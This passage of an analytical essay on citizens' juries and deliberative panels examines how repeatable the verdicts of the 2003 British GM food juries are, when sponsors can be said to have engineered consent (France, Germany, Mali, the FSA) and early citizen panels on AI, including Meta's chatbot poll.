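Panels' judgments would be hard to check properly against later events, for two reasons. First, most of what panels write is not a prediction. "Treatment should come before enhancement" cannot turn out false, and a conditional verdict is hard to score if nobody met the conditions. Second, warnings can prevent the harm they describe. If a panel's fear of nanoparticles leads to strict rules and nobody falls ill, the panel may have been alarmist, or its warning may have prevented illness.

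Researchers would also need to compare panelists with experts who made forecasts at the same time, and experts were often wrong too. Macnaghten cites a 2008 projection by the consultancy Lux Research that the nanotechnology market would exceed $4 trillion by 2015. The firm later put sales of products containing nanotechnology at about $1.6 trillion for 2014. To make such comparisons possible, organisers could ask panelists and witnesses how likely a few events are by a set date, such as a hospital offering a given implant within ten years, and keep the answers.

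## Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

Most panels' judgments are hard to check against later events, but organisers can check whether a second panel agrees with the first. Supporters of citizens' juries often assume the two would agree. Taylor (2003), in *No wiser and no better informed*, proposed a televised jury on GM food and argued that any representative group given the same evidence would have reached the same conclusions. Of the three British juries that considered GM food and crops that year, one voted to allow GM food on sale and two called for a halt.

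### How far chance can move a vote

Suppose that 40% of the public would approve of a technology after studying it, and that an organiser draws 15 jurors at random. If each juror is an independent draw, the chance that exactly k of them approve is

C(15, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(15−k)

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of 15. Adding up the results for k from 8 to 15 gives about 21%. One jury in five would therefore approve a technology that most informed people would reject. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of support.

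| Informed public that would approve | Chance that a jury of 15 approves | Chance that two juries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 21% | 34% |
| 30% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Two juries will usually agree when opinion is lopsided, but when it is evenly split, a second jury has only a 50% chance of agreeing with the first. An evenly split public would produce a vote of 9–6 or stronger in favour about 30% of the time, and an equally strong vote against just as often. By the usual 95% standard, a 9–6 vote is compatible with informed support anywhere from 32% to 84%.

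A unanimous finding is much more informative. If 80% of informed people held a view, all 15 jurors would share it only about 4% of the time. Unanimity among independent jurors therefore suggests that a large majority of informed people would agree.

But jurors who have talked for days are not independent. Suppose a jury starts 8–7 against a crop, and one juror who used to farm speaks well for it and wins over two others. The vote becomes 9–6 in favour, and a second jury without that farmer might have stayed against. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike jurors on the same panel are than jurors on different panels. A panel of n people then provides about as much information as

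n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With an invented ρ of 0.1, a jury of 15 is worth about six. In a standard model of such correlated votes, the chance of approval when only 40% of the informed public approve rises from 21% to about 31%.

Discussion can also make juries more alike. If every jury hears that a plant cannot be taken back once released, and most people find this persuasive, opinion will move the same way in each jury. However, unanimity after discussion is weaker evidence of agreement, because a reluctant juror may accept a sentence in the report just to get it finished.

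### Britain's three juries on GM food

In 2003 the British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The Food Standards Agency held a citizens' jury in Slough that April. Newcastle University ran two simultaneous juries, known as the GM Juries, in Newcastle upon Tyne and St Albans. The government also sponsored the *GM Nation?* debate, which combined open meetings with the ten recruited groups that Evans and Plows favoured.

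| | Slough jury | GM Juries | *GM Nation?*, open debate | *GM Nation?*, recruited groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should GM foods be available to buy in the UK? | Jurors helped to set the agenda | Open discussion | Open discussion |
| Organiser | Opinion Leader Research, a research firm | Newcastle University | A steering board and local volunteers | Consultants to the steering board |
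| Funder | Food Standards Agency | Greenpeace, the Consumers' Association, the Co-operative Group and Unilever | British government | British government |
| People | 15 | 30, in two juries | Thousands | 77, in ten groups |
| Length | Three days | Six or eight weeks (accounts differ) | Separate meetings over about six weeks | Two meetings, two weeks apart |
| Evidence | Witnesses from industry, retail, consumer and campaign groups | Witnesses including a food policy professor and a small farmer | A booklet and a video | Participants' own reading |
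| GM food on sale | Yes, by 9 to 6 | Halt | No vote | No vote |
| Growing GM crops | More time needed, unanimously | Halt | Just over half said never | Not without more tests and proven benefits |

The Slough jurors deliberated for two hours. According to FoodNavigator's *FSA jury finds GM foods 'not guilty'* (2003), the majority trusted the safety measures, wanted consumers to have a choice and did not want Britain to fall behind other countries. All 15 wanted public education, monitoring and labels, with a logo on GM products.

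The Newcastle and St Albans juries heard more evidence over a longer period. GMWatch's *Impact of GM crops still causing concern* (2003), a campaign site's summary of their report, says both called for a halt because they saw no evidence of benefit and favoured precaution. Their opposition was also conditional. A news report, *GM moratorium ‘should continue’*, says they thought conventional farming was currently just as damaging, and could accept GM crops that let farmers use fewer chemicals. They wanted labels on anything that might contain GM ingredients and on anything fed on them. They also wanted the law to divide liability more equally between farmers and GM companies.

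All three juries opposed growing GM crops immediately, but they disagreed about whether GM food should be sold. Slough voted 9 to 6 in favour of sale, so the result would have reversed if two of the nine had voted the other way. Chance alone could explain the disagreement, but not especially well. If 40% of informed people had wanted GM food on sale, nine or more of 15 independent jurors would have voted for it about 10% of the time.

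The question put to jurors may also have affected the verdict. A person who would never eat GM food can still vote to let other people buy it, and choice was one of the Slough majority's main reasons. In an extract in GMWatch's *How the FSA's "citizens' jury" was fixed*, the Newcastle organisers report that one Slough witness predicted a yes on first seeing the question. They also criticise the agency for not having an oversight panel of interested groups, which the GM Juries had. The Newcastle team was defending its own method, but its point about the question is sound. The agency asked only about food on sale, which separated the subject that divided jurors from the one on which they agreed.

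The juries also differed in length, witnesses, organiser, funder and town, so nobody can say which difference produced the different answers. The two GM Juries do not count as independent tests either, because they shared an organiser, funders and a design. An ideal test would give two juries the same question and evidence but separate facilitators, to show how much the verdict depends on the people taking part. Repeating the exercise with a different briefing would show how much it depends on the material.

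### Did the agency hide the unanimous finding?

In its press release of 7 April, the agency headlined the vote in favour of sale and said that "a number of jurors" had concerns about matters including the environmental impact of growing GM crops. A month later Sue Mayer, who directed the campaign group GeneWatch UK and had been a witness, received the full report. Her press release, reproduced as GMWatch's *Food Standards Agency hides unanimous findings of citizens’ jury* (2003), quotes the jury's unanimous conclusion that farmers should not start growing GM crops until there had been more time to understand the long-term environmental effects. Mayer accused the agency of spin, and pointed out that its chief executive had also left the finding out of a radio discussion with her.

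The agency answered a similar accusation in The Grocer, a trade magazine. It said that every juror had approved the wording of the press release, including the concerns about crops and the environment, and that it had published the same conclusions in board papers and discussed them at a public meeting.

If the board papers contained the finding, "hides" is too strong a word. But "a number of jurors" is a poor description of all 15, even if the jurors accepted that wording at the end of a three-day event. The agency had a partial excuse because environmental questions were outside its remit, but the government was about to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops. Anyone who compared only the headlines would have thought the Slough jury contradicted the GM Juries on everything.

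In a report to the board, reproduced in GMWatch's *FSA slated by its Consumer Committee* (2003), the agency's own Consumer Committee noted that the views the agency had collected matched other research in Britain and Europe. People worried about long-term effects, wanted better labels and saw no obvious benefits to consumers. The agency had also consulted young people and people on low incomes, so the match is not evidence about the jury alone. The committee questioned whether a single jury was the best method, given how few people could take part.

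### Who counted as the general public

*GM Nation?* shows how much a result can depend on recruitment. Anyone could attend its open meetings, return one of its 36,557 feedback forms or write in, but for the ten groups, consultants looked for people with no previous involvement. *Consulting citizens* (Lezaun and Soneryd, 2007) reports that the consultants excluded anyone who had taken part in earlier research on GM, or who in the previous five years had worked in journalism, public relations, the biotechnology industry or gene research, or for a campaign group concerned with biotechnology. Farmers could join only if they said they had a completely open mind.

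The steering board's findings, reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003), compare the two sets of people.

| Subject | Open debate | Recruited groups |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Mostly doubt, suspicion or rejection | Mostly uncertainty |
| Growing GM crops in Britain | Just over half said never; almost all the rest set new conditions | Not without more trials, firm regulation and benefits to society |
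| Benefits to developing countries | A majority expected none | A majority expected some |
| Government and multinational companies | Widespread mistrust | Widespread mistrust |
| Information | A strong wish for facts from trusted sources | The same |

Both sets of participants opposed early commercial growing and raised similar concerns. They differed most on outright refusal, which was common in the open debate but not in the recruited groups. Over the two weeks, the recruits grew more cautious but also more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine.

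The government treated the recruited groups as a "control" on the open meetings, and stressed that the recruits' main feeling was uncertainty. But the groups differed from the open meetings both in who took part and in what participants did, since the recruits read about GM and kept diaries between two private meetings. They were not a true control, because either difference could have caused a difference in opinion.

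Lezaun and Soneryd also found circular reasoning in the official report. It assumed that ordinary people seldom thought about GM crops, and so concluded that anyone who came to a meeting or wrote a letter was unusual. The ideal participant became somebody with no opinion. Lezaun and Soneryd compare this participant with the "idiot" of ancient Greece, a private person who took no part in politics.

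A Swedish forum on mobile phone radiation in 2004 and 2005 brought together phone companies, regulators and people who believed the radiation made them ill. Nobody visibly changed sides, although an official thought the forum had established useful contacts. An organiser who recruits people without opinions can expect views to shift more than one who invites people already involved in the dispute. The two kinds of panel could easily reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

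A survey supports the government on one point. The official evaluators of *GM Nation?* commissioned the polling company MORI to question the public just after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* quotes the evaluators' conclusion that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. But the survey respondents had no briefing, so their answers don't show what they would have thought after studying the subject. Even so, 85% said too little was known about the long-term health effects, a common worry in the debate too.

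As Evans and Plows argued, the recruited groups were therefore probably the better guide, at least to how many people rejected GM crops outright. But no survey can show whether ministers should discount the views of people who cared enough to attend a meeting.

### What the six American panels had in common

The NCTF's six panels had the same subject, method and timetable, so they are easier to compare than the British exercises. Hamlett and colleagues counted how many of the panels' reports included each theme.

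| Panels | Themes |
|---|---|
| Six | Effective regulation; public information, including more citizen panels and teaching in schools |
| Five | Fair access; treating disease before enhancing healthy people, with a say for stakeholders in research decisions; monitoring and international safety standards; public and private investment to maximise the benefits |
| Four | Ethicists in decision-making; privacy; the role of health insurance |
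| Three | Military or terrorist use; environmental damage; civil liberties and the right to refuse enhancement |

If one panel raised a theme on this list, another panel chosen at random would have raised it about 73% of the time. That figure overstates agreement between panels, because the list leaves out anything that only one or two panels mentioned.

The themes are also broader than the recommendations. All six panels worried about regulation, but some wanted a new agency and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. A congressional committee would need to know which they wanted. Four panels asked whether insurers should have to pay, but they did not necessarily agree on the answer.

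The panels also didn't reach these themes independently, because they shared a briefing document, experts and online sessions. If a panelist in Georgia mentioned privacy online, panelists in Colorado could take it up the following weekend. Disagreement between the panels is therefore more informative than agreement. Half the panels left out the right to refuse enhancement, even though they could have heard about it from the others.

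The panels did not vote for or against human enhancement, but the questionnaires give a rough substitute. Cobb reports each panel's average on three scales from 1 to 3. A higher score means seeing more benefit than risk on one scale, more worry on another and more hope on the third.

| Scale | Range of the six averages before | Range after |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits compared with risks | 1.8 to 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
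| Worry | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Hope | 2.2 to 2.8 | 2.4 to 2.8 |

By the end, the six panels' averages on benefits and risks spanned only 0.2 of a point. Averages from unrelated groups of about 11 people with as much internal disagreement would typically have spanned about 0.6. The shared sessions may have brought the panels together, but this could also be chance, since the panels differed as much on worry after the forum as before it. The early averages on benefits and risks are also unreliable, because more than half the panelists started without an opinion.

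### Do groups push themselves to extremes?

Psychologists and legal scholars have found that discussion often moves a group further in the direction its members already lean, an effect called group polarisation. This could make verdicts much harder to repeat. Two juries from an evenly split public might start at 9–6 for a technology and 9–6 against it. If four members of each minority then switched sides, the juries would finish at 13–2 for and 13–2 against. A reader would see two confident verdicts, although the juries initially differed by only three votes.

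Cobb tested for a version of this in which people join the majority because it is larger, regardless of how good its arguments are. If that happened, each panel should have moved further from the midpoint of a scale, in the direction it already leaned, and opinions within the panel should have become more alike.

On benefits and risks, only the Arizona panel moved as predicted, from 2.1 to 2.3, and that change was not statistically significant. Colorado moved significantly against the prediction, from 1.8, where risks predominated, to 2.2, where benefits did. Opinions became more varied in five of the six panels. On worry, only Wisconsin moved as predicted, and only slightly (1.9 to 1.8). All six panels started out hopeful, and four became more so, though not significantly. Overall, six of 18 averages moved in the predicted direction.

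Cobb rules out social pressure as the cause of the changes in opinion, but panels of 6 to 14 people are too small to support that conclusion, because a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Chance can also hide polarisation. If a small panel's first average is unusually high, it will tend to fall back at the next measurement, which could cancel out a rise caused by the majority's influence.

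Cobb suggests that panelists may have avoided polarisation because few already had strong views on human enhancement, so there was often no settled majority to join. He warns that a forum on a more contentious subject, such as stem cells, might turn out differently. The result is therefore more reassuring about panels on obscure technologies than about a 2003 jury on GM food, which newspapers and campaigners had already argued over for years.

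### Why concerns repeat more reliably than votes

Concerns are more likely than votes to recur in a second jury because one juror is enough to raise a concern. If only one person in five would think of asking who pays for contamination, a jury of 15 independent people would include at least one of them 96% of the time, and two juries would both include one 93% of the time. The concern still needs other jurors' support to get into the report, but supporters of a technology can usually accept labels or further research because they give up little by doing so. When jurors are divided on a yes-or-no question, the verdict has to side with one group.

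The Slough jury and the GM Juries all wanted labels and more knowledge of the environmental effects before farmers grew GM crops. The recruited groups of *GM Nation?* also wanted more tests. Dryzek and colleagues found similar caution among panels in several countries. This agreement doesn't prove the concerns were right, since people in Britain had all lived through BSE and read much the same news. Still, a minister could reasonably have expected another British jury to ask for labels, but could not have relied on it to repeat the 9–6 vote.

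Some verdicts do repeat, since none of the three juries wanted farmers to start growing GM crops at once. If the agency had asked the Slough jury about growing rather than sale, the headline would probably have matched the one from Newcastle and St Albans. A sponsor who wants a dependable answer should therefore publish the vote on each recommendation, so that readers can tell a narrow majority from a unanimous view.

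More juries would make a close verdict somewhat more reliable. If 40% of informed people would approve, a single jury of 15 would favour approval 21% of the time. The majority verdict of three independent juries would do so about 12% of the time, and counting all 45 votes together would reduce this to about 9%. But if the three juries shared a slanted briefing, they could agree with one another and still differ from a jury that had heard the other side.

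## Sponsors and the charge of engineered consent

When several juries share a slanted briefing, critics usually suspect the sponsor of slanting it. The sponsor may be a ministry, a regulator, a campaign group or, more recently, an AI company. But "engineered consent" can mean three things. Suppose a ministry that wants farmers to grow genetically modified maize pays for a panel. It could rig the inputs by choosing experts who favor the crop. It could narrow the question, so that panelists fairly discuss how to regulate the maize but never ask whether the country needs it. Or it could misuse the result by ignoring the panel's report or quoting only the sentences it likes.

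A ministry can be innocent of one charge and guilty of another, and each needs different evidence.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rigging the inputs | The sponsor's allies chose the experts, the briefing or the panelists | Panels return verdicts the sponsor did not want |
| Fixing the question | Panelists could not compare alternatives, or the main decision came first | A panel changes what gets researched or developed |
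| Misusing the result | The sponsor gives no reply, or quotes the report selectively | The sponsor answers each recommendation, or changes its decision |

### Who controlled the inputs in France

The French government announced its citizens' conference in November 1997, in the same press release as its decision to let farmers grow a GM maize made by Novartis. It assigned the conference to OPECST, a parliamentary office for technology assessment, which insisted that ministers have no influence on the process. But the organiser, the Socialist deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut, was already conducting his own inquiry into GM crops, and Marris and Joly describe how it shaped the conference.

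The steering committee included four scientists who were advising Le Déaut and three social scientists, but no company, farmers' union or campaign group. It set the themes for the lectures at the preparatory weekends, taking them from Le Déaut's private hearings. The panel had to choose its experts from people he had already heard. A marketing agency recruited the panelists, because the committee feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines" sent by pressure groups.

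Le Déaut also planned to keep the names of the committee members and lecturers secret and published them only after environmental groups protested. His office turned down several researchers who wanted to evaluate the conference. Some environmental groups concluded that the organisers were deliberately excluding them and refused to take part.

This gave a few people a great deal of control, but the panel heard from more than one side. Novartis and Monsanto supplied experts, while Greens, campaigners and the small farmers' union Confédération Paysanne urged the panel to ask for a moratorium. The panelists interrupted speakers so often that the newspaper *Libération* called them discourteous. Marris and Joly explain the organisers' choices mainly by a French tradition that treats public servants as impartial and interest groups as partisan. Organisers who believed this could sincerely regard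 seven academics as a neutral committee, so the groups' suspicion was understandable even if nobody intended to deceive them.

British campaigners had made a similar accusation in 1994, saying that the organisers of the plant biotechnology conference belonged to the pro-GM lobby. The panel responded by sending its facilitator and everyone from the steering committee out of the room while it wrote its report. This kept the organisers from influencing the drafting, but they had already influenced the briefing and the list of experts.

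### The resignations of 2010

Britain's Food Standards Agency faced the same suspicion in 2010 while preparing a national dialogue on GM food. Helen Wallace, director of GeneWatch UK, resigned from the steering group in May and called the plan a public relations exercise for the GM industry. Brian Wynne, the group's vice-chair, resigned in June. He thought the agency was too committed to GM food to hold an open debate about it. The agency denied any bias. In September the new government stopped the project before members of the public had met.

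No panel saw a briefing or questioned a witness, so nobody can check whether the accusation of rigging was right. The resignations show that critics on a steering group can alert outsiders early. But a critic can resign only once, and then has no say over the materials.

### What unwelcome verdicts prove

Panels often did not tell sponsors what they wanted to hear, which is evidence against the charge that sponsors routinely rigged them. The GM food panels that Dryzek and colleagues compared were more cautious than governing elites, and neither the industrial biotechnology dialogue nor *GM Nation?* gave officials the result they wanted.

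These results show that sponsors don't fully control the verdict, but they could still influence it. Suppose 40% of informed people would approve of a crop. A fairly briefed jury of 15, deciding by majority vote, would then approve it about 21% of the time. If a slanted briefing raised individual approval to 50%, the sponsor's chance of success would more than double, yet half of juries would still reject the crop. To detect a slant of this size, researchers would have to compare panels given different briefings, which they have rarely done.

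Unwelcome verdicts also do not show whether the sponsor fixed the question in advance or misused the result. A panel can demand much stricter labels than the ministry wanted, yet never have had the chance to ask for a different kind of farming.

### Regulation was open, innovation was not

Levidow (2009) makes the fullest case that sponsors fix the question. *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?* compares exercises on farm biotechnology in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain. He argues that they "biotechnologise democracy", helping to hold governments to account for how they regulated GM crops but not for the decision to develop them.

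Germany is his clearest example. In 1991–92 the Berlin Science Centre ran an assessment of crops engineered to survive weedkillers, with money from a ministry that was promoting biotechnology. The fifty or so participants included supporters and opponents of the crops, regulators, and farming and consumer organisations, but no lay people. Environmental groups wanted to start from the problem of weeds and compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The organisers refused and limited the assessment to the risks and benefits of the crops.

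That choice put the opponents at a disadvantage. The state had no ground for a ban unless they could prove a risk, but the law did not require supporters to prove a benefit. Participants also had to comment on long expert reports, and one campaigner complained that the organisers had destroyed participation "by throwing paper on top of people". The environmental groups withdrew before the assessment reported its conclusions.

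Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the exercise, replied that nobody can claim scientific support for a position and then reject science as a neutral judge. This is a good answer to a group that leaves because the evidence is going against it, but it doesn't answer the complaint about weeds, since the organisers could also have asked for a scientific comparison of the alternatives.

In 2003 the British government ran *GM Nation?* alongside a separate scientific review and a study of costs and benefits. Levidow describes a Royal Society meeting for the scientific review at which speakers were free to say that the world needed GM crops to feed itself, but when others questioned this, the chair cut them off for going beyond science.

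In Denmark the public had more influence. Campaigners and official bodies organised hundreds of local meetings around the 1987 consensus conference, and regulators later had to consider how GM crops would change farmers' use of weedkillers. Danish officials pressed the European Union to adopt the same test, and it did so in the late 1990s. Levidow counts this as a gain in regulation only, but a company that must show how its crop affects weedkiller use has a reason to develop different crops. Regulation and innovation are therefore less separate than his argument requires. Novo Nordisk, for example, changed its research plans after the 1992 panel on animals.

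Much of Levidow's evidence is second-hand. In an earlier version, *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (2007), he explains that he attended only the public conclusion of the 1994 British conference and one meeting of the 2003 scientific review. His account of France relies heavily on Marris and Joly, so the two works are not independent evidence about the French conference. He also chose prominent cases that critics had already written about.

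At least one sponsor has let the public influence a decision about research. In 2008 the British funding council EPSRC held a dialogue on nanotechnology in medicine before it chose which projects to support, and used the participants' preferences in writing its call for proposals. Participants could discuss the purpose of the research because the council had not yet spent the money. The French panel, by contrast, met seven months after its government had approved the maize.

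### Asking for trust

Some sponsors want a debate but keep their own plans out of it. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, traces this to the reason many institutions give for consulting the public, which is that people have stopped trusting them. An institution that starts from this loss of trust looks for the fault in the public. Officials first said that people opposed nuclear power or GM crops because they did not understand the science. After a House of Lords committee rejected this explanation in 2000, Wynne argues, officials replaced it with others that also found fault with the public: people did not understand that science is uncertain, did not know the benefits, or lacked trust.

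His best evidence is a British government plan for science from 2004. In it, the government promised early public debate on the ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts of new technologies, so that they would not be "held back by public scepticism brought about through poor engagement". It did not invite anyone to discuss why it wanted the technologies or who would own them, although people in focus groups had often asked such questions.

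A sponsor that reasons this way can't learn much about itself from a panel. It treats a rise in public trust as a sign that the dialogue worked and a fall as a sign that it was badly run, so it never has to consider that people might distrust it because of something it did.

But Wynne's argument has a similar weakness, because he could read public hostility as a reasonable response to institutions and public approval as a sign that the institution had narrowed the debate. His essay interprets official statements and draws on earlier fieldwork, so it is better evidence of how institutions talk about the public than of what they do after a dialogue. Researchers could test his argument by recording whether sponsors ever change a goal, a budget or an ownership rule because of what participants said about purposes. The EPSRC dialogue would count as a partial exception to his argument.

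### When the sponsor wants calm

Some sponsors care more about ending the dispute over a technology than about winning approval for it. *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) takes its title from Tony Blair, who told the Royal Society in 2002 that he wanted Britain to be such a nation. Horst and Irwin find the same hope in many European policy documents, which recommend public dialogue to prevent conflict but seldom explain how it would produce agreement.

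Ministries in other countries that copy Denmark's three-day conference to calm people down partly misunderstand the Danish tradition. Horst and Irwin connect Danish consensus with N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who wanted ordinary people to learn through discussion and decide together what was good for the country. In this tradition, lay people have standing because they know everyday life and can consider the community as a whole, while experts know only their own fields. Consensus therefore includes a good deal of suspicion towards experts, and Danes value the conference partly because it challenges authority.

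The French went further and called their event a citizens' conference, because everyone involved agreed that "consensus conference" would suggest heavy-handed manipulation. The facilitator still gave the panel essentially the Danish instructions, which ask for the widest possible agreement and allow minority opinions only where views differ greatly. That rule can hide dissent even without pressure from the sponsor, because a panelist with a mild objection has no way to record it.

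Horst and Irwin argue that people should judge such exercises by more than their effect on policy, because a public debate also expresses what kind of country its citizens want. They don't accuse organisers of producing false agreement. But a panelist who gives up several weekends may have been told that she was advising parliament. If the conference mainly expresses national values, organisers ought to tell her that at the start.

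A sponsor can also weaken the organiser. In January 2002 the new Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked expert committees as "arbiters of taste" that threatened free popular debate. His government's list of bodies to close even included the Danish Board of Technology, which survived that time but with less money.

### What the French sponsor did with the report

French ministers had called the conference a new way of making decisions, but they never said what they would do with the panel's advice and never explicitly replied to it afterwards. Because they had made no commitment, they could depart from the advice without breaking a promise and still claim the panel's support.

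Le Déaut submitted his own report about a week after the panel presented its conclusions. His report drew on eight months of expert hearings, so some people doubted that the panel could have influenced it much. He cited the panel often and supported most of its recommendations. He disagreed with it on antibiotic marker genes, some of which he would have judged case by case. The panel also wanted a citizens' group inside the expert committee that assessed GM crops, whereas he wanted to keep the two separate.

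Levidow sees this as an expert speaking for citizens while preserving the experts' monopoly on advice. The criticism about the monopoly is fair, but Le Déaut printed the panel's full report as an annex and explained where he disagreed. Readers could compare the panel's report with his own text, which the Food Standards Agency's press release about its 2003 jury did not allow.

### The farmers' jury in Mali

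Critics of GM crops have influenced panels too. In January 2006, the regional government of Sikasso, a cotton-growing region of Mali, convened 45 farmers for five days to consider GM cotton. It asked two researchers from European institutes to lead the organising, and both were committed to small farmers' movements and to farming with fewer industrial inputs. Swiss and Dutch government agencies paid about 90% of the cost.

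The organisers took more precautions against rigged inputs than the French had. They drew 269 farmers by stratified random sampling and chose the jury from them. The jurors worked in four groups, one for women and the others for large, medium and small producers, so that wealthier men would not dominate. Witnesses spoke for and against GM cotton, and jurors called seven of them back for more questions. An oversight panel under a former government minister watched the proceedings and judged them balanced. But the organisers had chosen this panel themselves, through a committee that included the two researchers.

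Monsanto, the Syngenta Foundation, the French cotton company Dagris and the American aid agency USAID, all promoters of the technology, declined to testify in Mali. The foundation's director said it would not take part in something it could not control. In France, the critics had been the ones to refuse. Both boycotts made the evidence more one-sided, which gave those who stayed away another reason to call the process biased.

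| | Germany, 1991–92 | France, 1998 | Mali, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A research institute, with money from a ministry promoting biotechnology | A parliamentary office | A regional government, with researchers critical of industrial farming |
| Who stayed away or left | Environmental groups | Several environmental groups | Seed and cotton companies, and a donor that promoted GM crops |
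| Could participants compare alternatives? | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Response to the result | Policy continued | No explicit reply | Government postponed a law that GM crops required |

All four groups of jurors rejected GM cotton, yet in neighbouring Burkina Faso about 80,000 farmers were growing it by 2010, an adoption rate of 65%. Those farmers were not choosing freely either, since they depended on cotton companies for their seed. The difference could mean that studying the subject turned the Malian farmers against the crop, or that something in the process pushed them all the same way. Two Indian farmers, for instance, told them about suicides after GM cotton had failed. The jurors also used a loaded term for a genetically modified organism, which in Bambara, the local language, meant "transformed mother".

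Burkina Faso had given up GM cotton by 2016 because its fibres were too short. This supports the jury's caution but does not prove that the process was fair, because a slanted panel can still reach a sensible verdict.

The question was much wider than in Germany. Jurors helped expand it from GM cotton to the future of farming in Mali. Some asked for a say in agricultural research, and the women's group wanted support for local seeds and organic cotton. But a wide question can steer people too. A farmer might welcome the new seed if asked how to protect her cotton from insects, but think first of dependence on a foreign company if asked what kind of farming she wants for her children.

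The Malian government took the result seriously enough to put off the law it needed before anyone could introduce GM crops, though parliament passed a biosafety law in 2008. The jury therefore compares well with most European panels on misuse of the result, but it deserves the same questions about rigged inputs as a panel that Monsanto had helped to organise.

### Too few people to guide policy?

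Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has a different objection. In *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?* (2011), he argues that public meetings attract few and untypical people, so they are a poor guide to policy even when the organisers are honest. He thinks governments should rely on good surveys to find out public opinion.

He is right that a panel of 15 volunteers can't measure public opinion, but defenders reply that a panel has another purpose. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that a small group can represent the range of arguments in a society even if it doesn't reflect how many people hold each one. Surveys also have trouble measuring public opinion on an unfamiliar technology, because people hardly have opinions about it yet, as the 2008 poll on nanotechnology showed.

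Levidow adds that the complaint about numbers wrongly implies that a perfectly representative panel could tell the government what to do, when ministers also have their own plans and answer to voters. That is a good reply to anyone who demands that panels decide policy, but Scheufele's point still applies to a minister who presents the views of 15 people as those of "the public".

Panels and surveys work well together. A panel can discover that people care about who pays for contamination, and a survey can then measure how many share that concern. The objection that a panel is too small to be representative becomes suspect when a sponsor raises it only after an unwelcome verdict, since the panel was just as small when the sponsor paid for it. The French parliamentary office was at least consistent, because it stressed before the conference that the panel would not be representative.

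### Making steering visible

Organisers cannot remove every influence, because somebody has to choose a question and invite the witnesses, but they can leave records that let an outsider see what they did.

| Possible steering | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Friendly witnesses | Every invitation and refusal, and who suggested each name |
| A slanted briefing | The drafts, with the objections of reviewers from both sides |
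| A question that excludes alternatives | The changes panelists asked for, and the organisers' reasons for refusing |
| Pressure while the panel writes | A film of the sessions, and a private vote on each recommendation |
| Selective quotation | The panel's own summary, published on the same day as the sponsor's |
| Silence afterwards | A dated promise to answer each recommendation, with reasons |

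An evaluator should examine these records. Neither the sponsor nor the organisers should choose the evaluator, but a university or an audit office could. Critics and supporters could also each name one observer, who would publish any disagreement without having to resign.

Records are less useful if the important decision has already been made. Levidow recommends holding panels at key moments in government decision-making and letting them examine the problem that supposedly requires the technology, along with other solutions. A sponsor could show that it accepts this by publishing a short statement before recruitment begins that names the decision still open and describes a verdict that would change its mind. In November 1997, the French government would have had to disclose in such a statement that farmers could already grow the maize, regardless of the panel's verdict.

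## Citizen panels on AI

In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government drew 60 people by lot to spend three weekends in Brussels considering the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in the EU. The panel started in February, according to The Living Library's *The citizen's panel on AI issues its report*. By then, negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The introduction to the panel's report, published by the consultancy Missions Publiques, presents AI as part of the presidency's plan to make European industry more competitive. The panelists' nine key messages came too late to change the Act, but they could still influence how officials applied it.

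The table lists this panel with five other exercises. One of them was about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for their users, for example by booking a trip.

| Date | Subject | People | Who convened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta, with Stanford University |
| From February 2024 | AI in the EU | 60 in Belgium | The Belgian presidency |
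| October 2025 | Colorado's law on AI | 254 in the United States, 52 of them in a separate Colorado sample | Stanford University |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 in the United States and India | Stanford University, with six companies |
| March and April 2026 | Regulation of AI in healthcare | 75 or 78 in England and Wales | The Health Foundation, for a commission set up by a British regulator |
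| September to November 2026 | Democracy, with AI as one topic | About 150 from all EU countries | The European Commission |

### Chatbots in four countries

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held its deliberative poll on chatbots over one weekend. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 in the control group answered both questionnaires.

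Participants considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted this material and provided many of the experts who answered questions. Between the expert sessions, participants talked by video in 166 groups moderated by software.

| Country | Had used ChatGPT or similar, before | After | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
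| Brazil | 62.0% | 74.3% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 61.7% | 69.0% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 64.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 59.5% | 71.3% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Views of AI improved in all four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States). Chang and colleagues tested the changes as if each participant had decided alone, but people had spent the weekend in groups of about nine. If group members influence one another even slightly (a correlation of 0.1, again an invented figure), the margin of error grows by about 35%. Only Spain's rise would then be statistically significant on its own, though four rises together are still unlikely to be chance.

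The control group makes this poll stronger than the NCTF, which had none. The comparison is still imperfect, because 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire but only 39% of the people invited to deliberate turned up. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in the subject than people who fill in a form.

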